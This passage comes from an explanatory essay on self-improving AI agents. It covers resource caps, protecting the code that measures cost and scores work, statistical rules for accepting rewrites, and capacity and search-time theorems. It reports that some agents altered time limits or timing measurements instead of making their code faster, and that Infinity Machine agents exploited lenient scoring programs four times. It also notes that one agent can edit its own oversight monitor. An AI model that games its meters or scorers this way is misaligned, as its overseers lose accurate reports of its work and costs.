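The agent tried to pass this check only once, with working notes it had written for itself, and the system rejected them because of their cost. The Infinity Machine did improve on several published results in quantum information, but this is weak evidence for self-improvement because, according to Ganesan, his manual changes to the harness were decisive for several of the results.

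A cap can also affect an agent before the agent reaches it. The agents in the Infinity Machine have to save their best solution continually, because the cap can end a run at any model call. In one job, two of six agents judged that more searching was hopeless and returned the solution they had started with. One had estimated that it would need to check a billion candidates, too many for its budget. The three jobs without human help used between $7.59 and $9.97 each, so none reached the $30 limit.

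Agents may also keep a margin below a cap. In a chip-design task, Ganesan scored designs by the energy they used per calculation and gave zero to any that exceeded an area cap or missed a timing requirement. The energy fell by 77.7%. One agent held back a design that was another 1.6% better because it met a timing requirement so narrowly that it might have failed a second check.

### Who can edit the meter

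A penalty or cap needs a meter, the code that measures time or money and applies the limit. If the agent can edit the meter, it can raise its score by changing the meter instead of using fewer resources. Some agents have altered a time limit or a timing measurement rather than making their code faster.

The systems differ in how much the agent can edit. Robeyns and colleagues' agent can edit its own oversight mechanisms, including a separate model that checks on it every 30 seconds and can stop it. Two of the four benchmarks are also in its codebase. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its archive or the rule that chooses which version to rewrite. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it in the same line of work as the earlier Gödel Agent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents can also edit the procedure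 that makes their rewrites. The more an agent can edit, the more carefully its designer has to separate the code that measures its resource use from the rest of the system.

Ganesan makes this separation explicit by dividing the system into a genome, which the agent can edit, and a kernel, which it can't. The kernel contains the budget, the programs that score solutions, and the rules for accepting edits. It also keeps its own record of what the agent ran instead of relying on the agent's account. Agents see a public score while they work, but for tasks with hidden data, a private score on that data decides the result.

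Wei and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent may revise the checks it uses while working, but that the final assessment and the records it relies on should stay outside the code the agent can edit. They also recommend spending limits for actions with serious consequences, and permissions that expire. An agent that creates a tool should not gain the authority to use it for everything the tool can do.

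Agents can exploit flaws in a scoring program even when they can't edit it. Those in the Infinity Machine did this four times with lenient scoring programs, usually within a single round. Wei and colleagues likewise warn that protecting the final assessment doesn't stop an agent from exploiting its flaws.

A mistake in the scoring program can be just as harmful. One of the Infinity Machine's jobs was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The agent that wrote the task reversed the scoring range, and none of the automatic checks caught the error. As a result, a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while the record of 180 scored about 0.45. A new record of 179 would have scored about 0.36, and the system would not have reported it.

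The meter may also omit part of the cost. Ganesan reports a cost of $9.47 for model calls in a task that involved training a small language model. Renting the graphics processor for the training cost at least another $25. A cap on model calls would not have limited that expense, and the session ended only when it reached a separate spending limit at the rental company.

### Judging a rewrite too early

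A rewrite may use more time and tokens at first but save both later. Wei and colleagues report a demonstration in which Codex, a coding agent, created tools for processing spreadsheets and kept them for later tasks. On the first task, the agent made 3 tool calls instead of 13, but creating the tools raised the time from 15.5 to 24.0 seconds and token use by 15.7%. In a separate series of measurements, the agent with the tools was ahead after two tasks and had saved 23 seconds and about 110,000 tokens after five.

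A system that refused any rewrite taking more than 1.5 times as long on the first task would have rejected these tools, because they took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.5, or 1.55 times as long. A longer test would have shown the savings. Wei and colleagues treat the figures with caution because the two sets of measurements disagree about the extra time on the first task and nobody has repeated the runs with matched quality.

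Longer tests are expensive, however. Wei and colleagues give a rule that limits the risk of accepting a harmful rewrite. If a system considers K candidates in each of T rounds, and δ is the acceptable chance of ever accepting one that makes it worse, a candidate has to beat the current version on m new tasks by more than

√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m)

where the lead is the difference between their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula counts the candidates a system tries, whereas a capacity cap limits the set of models it can choose from.

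With 10 candidates in each of 10 rounds and a 5% risk, the rule would require a lead of about 50 percentage points on a 60-task test. It is this strict because it makes no assumption about how results vary from task to task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent was only 16.7 points ahead of the agent the machine started from.

Reducing the required lead to 10 points would take about 1,520 tasks. Running both the current version and one candidate on all of them would cost about $5,200 at $1.70 per task, the average for Robeyns and colleagues' final version. The tasks also have to be new in every round, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

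## Theorems on capacity and the cost of time, 2025 and 2026

Wei and colleagues' rule requires more test tasks as a system tries more candidates. Similarly, if a rewrite lets a program fit a wider range of patterns, the program needs more examples before a good fit is evidence about new cases. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when an agent that rewrites itself can still reliably learn from a limited number of examples. They are at Columbia University and are not the group behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

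### Capacity and guarantees

Capacity measures how many different patterns a learner's set of models can fit. For models that answer yes or no, Wang and colleagues use the VC dimension, which is the largest number d for which models in the set can label some group of d inputs in all 2^d possible ways.

Models that output yes for every number from some threshold upwards have a capacity of 1. They can label the number 3 either way, but no threshold gives yes for 3 and no for 7. Tables that list up to 100 inputs and output yes only for those have a capacity of 100. They can label any 100 inputs in every possible way, but no table can output yes for 101 different inputs.

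A distribution-free guarantee means that, for any accuracy and confidence a designer chooses, there is a number of examples with which the learner will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best model in its set. The same number is enough for any process that produces each example independently and does not change over time.

When a learner picks the model that best fits its examples, its error rates on those examples and on new cases can differ by an amount on the order of √(d/n), where d is the capacity and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, this is 0.1. With a capacity of 10,000 it is 1, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. A table with 10,000 entries can store all 10,000 examples and be no better than before on any other input.

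Capacity differs from the quantities that earlier designers penalized. A rewrite that only makes a program faster leaves its capacity unchanged. Program length sets an upper limit on capacity. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, and labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d different models, so d can't exceed L. But L has to include everything the model has learned, because a short program that keeps its examples in a growing data file can have unlimited capacity.

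### Which rewrites preserve the guarantee

An agent might rewrite its learning algorithm, its set of models, its architecture (such as the wiring of a neural network), the machine it runs on, or the rule that chooses its rewrites. Wang and colleagues treat these cases separately and reach nearly the same answer each time. The guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the set of all models the agent could reach through rewrites its utility function would accept has finite capacity.

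One direction has a short proof. If the pool has capacity K, the error term √(K/n) applies to every model in the pool simultaneously, so it applies to the agent's final model, whichever rewrites produced it.

For the other direction, suppose the capacity of the pool is infinite. Then for any number k, there are k inputs that the pool can label in every way. Let k be 20,000, label these inputs by coin tosses, and draw 10,000 examples from them at random with replacement. About 61% of the inputs will not appear among the examples, and the agent can only guess their labels, so it will be wrong on about 30% of new cases. Yet the pool contains a model that makes no mistakes. More examples would help with these 20,000 inputs, but k can always be larger, so no number of examples is enough for every case.

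An early version of the paper limited the capacity of each set of models separately, which is not sufficient. A set containing only one model has capacity 0, but an agent that can move from any such set to any other can still choose any model, including one that stores all its examples. A revision, titled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, therefore limits the capacity of the pool.

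Both directions are classical results of learning theory applied to the pool. The contribution is to identify the relevant set as everything the agent could become, rather than what it is now. For example, an agent with a 100-entry table lacks the guarantee if its utility function would let it add entries forever.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the utility function gives any bonus for capacity, and a rewrite that adds capacity without worsening the fit is always available, the agent will accept such rewrites forever. The bonus makes the result easy to prove, but an agent without one can also lose the guarantee if nothing limits its growth.

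Too little memory can be as harmful as too much capacity. The threshold models above have a capacity of only 1, so a learner with ordinary memory needs few examples. But if a rewrite leaves the learner with 8 bits of lasting storage, it has only 256 possible states and can produce at most 256 thresholds. When the right threshold lies between two of these, an unfavourable source of examples can keep the error high no matter how many examples the learner sees. A heavy penalty on memory could lead a program to make this rewrite.

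### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions for accepting a rewrite. The agent holds back some examples from training to use for validation.

1. The new model's error on the validation examples must be lower than the old model's by at least 2e + τ. Here e is the most by which validation error could differ from true error for any permitted model, and τ is a margin the designer chooses.
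2. The new set of models must lie within a fixed family whose capacity is at most K.

If e is correct, each accepted rewrite lowers the true error by at least τ. The new model's true error may be up to e higher than its validation error, and the old model's may be up to e lower, so the requirement subtracts 2e.

The rule is strict. With K = 100, τ = 0.01 and 10,000 validation examples, e is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors, so a rewrite has to cut the validation error by 21 percentage points. An agent could pass this test at most four times, even if it began by getting everything wrong. Lowering the requirement to 5 points would take about 250,000 validation examples.

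In return, the agent can reuse the validation examples for any number of rewrites, because e covers every model in the family. Wei and colleagues' rule requires new tasks in every round. Reuse is safe only if the designer fixes the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation examples.

Wang and colleagues suggest raising the cap in proportion to the square root of the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, this could mean a cap of 100 and an error term of 0.1. With a million, the cap would be 1,000 and the error term about 0.03. If the cap instead rose in proportion to the number of examples, the error term would never fall.

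For real systems, they suggest a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of parameters in a neural network, the size of the collection a program searches for information, or the number of functions in an agent's library. The substitute has to limit the whole pool of models that could pass, which is harder to establish than a limit on each model.

The agent also must not be able to loosen the rule. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) suggests placing the rule in an external approval system or in hardware. For the same reason, Ganesan kept the budget in a part of his system that the agent couldn't edit.

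### Whether a penalty could replace the cap

Suppose an agent's score is the share of training examples it gets right, minus 0.001 for each unit of capacity. The share can rise by at most 1, so the agent will never add more than 1,000 units. Its pool therefore has a finite capacity, and the guarantee holds without a cap. This works for any penalty that grows without limit, provided the value of a good fit is bounded. If value can keep growing in proportion to capacity, a penalty on capacity fails as the penalty on computation did for the program whose value grew as 0.2c.

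A finite capacity may still be too large to be useful. Suppose an agent with a capacity of 100 gets 9,000 of its 10,000 training examples right. A rewrite adds a table with an entry for each of the other 1,000, which raises the fit from 90% to 100% and the capacity to about 1,100. If the penalty is 0.00005 per unit of capacity, it rises by 0.05, less than the 0.1 gain in fit, so the agent accepts the rewrite. The agent has learned nothing about new cases, and the error term has risen from 0.1 to 0.33.

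Storing one more example improves the fit by 1/n, here 0.0001, so a larger penalty per example outweighs the benefit of storing them one by one. A designer can also subtract the error term √(d/n), which learning theorists call structural risk minimization. The table would then lose 0.23 and gain 0.1, so the agent would reject it. This is one of the few cases in which the problem, rather than the designer's preferences, determines how much the penalty counts against fit, although the constant factor in the error term still leaves some choice.

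### Large neural networks

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that large neural networks often do well where the bounds are uninformative. For a common type of network with W parameters, the upper limit on capacity grows as W log W. For a million parameters, the limit is about 20 million, again ignoring constants. With a million examples, the error term is then about 4.5, so a designer who relied on the bound would never use the network. Yet networks with more parameters than examples can predict new cases well.

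Wang and colleagues accept that a single oversized network may generalize, which they attribute to training methods that favour some models over others. But they argue that an agent that enlarges itself over hundreds of rewrites accumulates risk that no such preference can undo. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible source of examples. An agent gets examples from only some sources, and it may do well on those.

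The evidence is a small numerical experiment in the early version of the paper. An agent under the Two-Gate rule accepted a few rewrites and then stopped, with a loss of 0.350 on test data (lower is better). An agent that kept adding capacity reached 0.409, which is 17% higher. The experiment shows that the harm can happen, but not that it would happen to a large network with modern training.

The 2026 paper adds what it calls a toy comparison. It keeps the set of models fixed and instead limits training, by capping the total size of the learner's update steps at 2.40. Without the cap, the total reached 5.76. If the steps were all the same size, the capped learner made 15 updates and the uncapped learner made 36, so the cap effectively limits training time.

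| | Capped | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Improvement after a fixed correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a learner that looks just as competent but has become harder to correct. The averages support this interpretation, but the spread in the last row is several times the difference between the two learners, so the result is weak evidence even for this small model.

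### Learning as saved search time

The capacity theorem covers the number of examples but not running time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) studies tasks for which time is the main difficulty. These tasks come with a checker, such as a test suite for code or a program that verifies proofs. A solver that tries every possible answer will eventually find a correct one if one exists, so learning can shorten the search but can't improve the final accuracy.

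They start from the bound for Universal Search, which takes at most about 2^l times as long as the best solver for the task, where l is that solver's length in bits. They extend the idea to a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. They define the "proper time" of a successful chain as T/P, where T is the number of steps in the chain and P is the probability that the model produces it. A search that divides its time among many chains finds the successful one within about twice its proper time.

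Dividing by P keeps a program from appearing faster just because it guesses. A program that searches for a secret 20-bit string by trying every possibility may need 2^20 steps, or about a million. A program that instead guesses the first 10 bits at random and tries every possibility for the rest takes only 1,024 steps, but it succeeds one time in 1,024, so its proper time is also about a million steps.

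Training on past data can raise P. If a solution's probability rises from 2^−40 to 2^−25 and its length stays the same, the search becomes 2^15, or 32,768, times faster. The 15 bits are information that the data and the solution have in common. For example, if many past solutions contain the same routine, training can make that routine more probable as a unit, much as frozen code did in OOPS. Ten bits of useful advice in a prompt likewise make the search about 1,000 times faster, and a complete plan leaves only the T steps needed to carry it out.

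Achille and Soatto state as a theorem that the logarithm of the speed-up equals the shared information. They acknowledge that the theorem follows from their definitions by simple algebra, so its significance depends on whether proper time is the right measure. The theorem also doesn't count the time spent on training, and training is worthwhile only if enough later tasks benefit from it.

### How much past data can save

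A second theorem shows that the speed-up from training is limited by the complexity of the process that produces the tasks. Past tasks help with a new one only by providing information about that process. If the process can be described in 30 bits, training can save at most about 30 bits, which is a speed-up by a factor of roughly a billion, however much data there is. An untrained search could find the description itself, with a slowdown of about the same factor.

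Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the world is complex, which seems to contradict the usual preference for simple explanations. But the theorem only sets a maximum on how much training can help. If a complex source produces tasks that have little to do with one another, training saves little time.

To estimate the speed-up for real data, they assume a version of Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity in human language. It holds that two neighbouring stretches of text, each n tokens long, share an amount of information proportional to n^β, with β at about 0.8. From this they derive that training on n tokens saves about

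T^β − βT/n^(1−β)

bits on a solution of T tokens, when n is much larger than T. In their model of such text, the useful information consists of separate facts, some mentioned often and most of them rarely, and n tokens contain about n^β different facts. The table applies the formula to a solution of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Training tokens | Facts to store | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
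| 100,000 | 10,000 | 785 |
| 10 million | 398,000 | 1,266 |
| 1 billion | 15.8 million | 1,458 |
| no limit | no limit | 1,585 |

The first 10,000 facts save almost as much as all the others together, because the most useful facts are also the most common. A penalty on memory would therefore make the solver stop storing facts at some point. If the penalty per stored fact is a thousandth of the value of a saved bit, the best memory for this one solution holds about 110,000 facts.

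These figures depend on the assumption that Hilberg's law extends to the chains of thought that solve tasks. Achille and Soatto also warn that the formula clearly underestimates the data needed to train a model from scratch, partly because a real learner has to see a fact several times before recognizing it as useful.

### When time has no price

A solver with unlimited time can reach a perfect score by brute force. In Achille and Soatto's chess example, a search through all possible continuations would eventually find the best move without any training. They argue that as models and computing budgets grow, a model rewarded only for correct answers may learn less from its data, and they call such a model a savant.

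Take a task that an untrained search would solve in 2^50 steps, about 13 days at a billion steps per second. Under a cap of 2^20 steps, training has to save at least 30 bits. If the designer raises the cap to 2^40, it only has to save 10, and at 2^50 it doesn't have to save any. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the argument around it requires the direction given here.)

The calculation gives only the minimum a solver must learn. If the reward doesn't penalise time, a solver that has learned 30 bits gets the same reward as one that has learned nothing, so the reward favours neither learning nor brute force. Achille and Soatto's claim that learning eventually declines is an interpretation, which they state as an informal theorem and illustrate with a sketched curve, without measurements of real models. The decline also requires budgets large enough for brute force.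 If an untrained search would take 2^1,000 steps, a solver on any foreseeable computer would still need to learn.

They suggest subtracting λ log(T/P) from the reward. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of time adds a constant penalty λ, as in Kt. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and λ is 0.01. The untrained search above scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a solver that has learned 30 bits scores 0.8. Unlike a cap, this penalty still rewards learning after the solver is fast enough to finish.

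It does little to limit computation, though. The untrained search still scores 0.5, so running it for 13 days is better than giving up. A penalty of a billionth of a point per step would subtract about 0.001 points for 2^20 steps and more than a million points for 2^50, so the solver would not start the longer search.

For tasks in which answers can be better or worse, Achille and Soatto do use a fixed penalty per token, and they adopt a stopping rule from economics. Each possible continuation of the search gets an index z, the score of the best answer so far at which the expected improvement from trying that continuation would equal its token penalty. Suppose a continuation takes 1,000 tokens, with a penalty of 0.0001 points each, and has a 20% chance of producing a perfect answer, which scores 1 point. Then 0.2 × (1 − z) = 0.1, so z is 0.5. The solver should try this continuation if its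 best answer so far scores 0.4, and stop if that answer scores 0.6 and no other continuation has an index above 0.6. The rule is optimal if the continuations are independent and the solver knows the chances in advance, but the solver would have to learn to estimate those chances.

### Storing more or storing less

The two papers lead to opposite advice about size. Wang and colleagues cap what a model can store, while Achille and Soatto want a model to retain as much as possible from its data, because a fact that was useless for past tasks may speed up a later one. The difference comes from whether the program can check its answers. If it can, a misleading memory wastes some time but doesn't produce a wrong answer. If it can't, the program may act on a pattern that was only a coincidence in its examples.

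Achille and Soatto therefore favour programs with large libraries of tools and special-purpose routines. A solver that often needs the same calculation could call a stored routine in one step instead of writing out hundreds of steps each time. As with the lookup table, whether the library counts as an improvement depends on how program length is weighed against time.

Many tasks fall between the two cases. Achille and Soatto give the example of an animal that could in principle use the laws of physics to work out how objects fall, but not quickly enough to survive. It may do better to memorize that a feather falls slowly, although this is false in a vacuum. A strict cap on capacity could rule out the memorized shortcuts that let the animal act in time.
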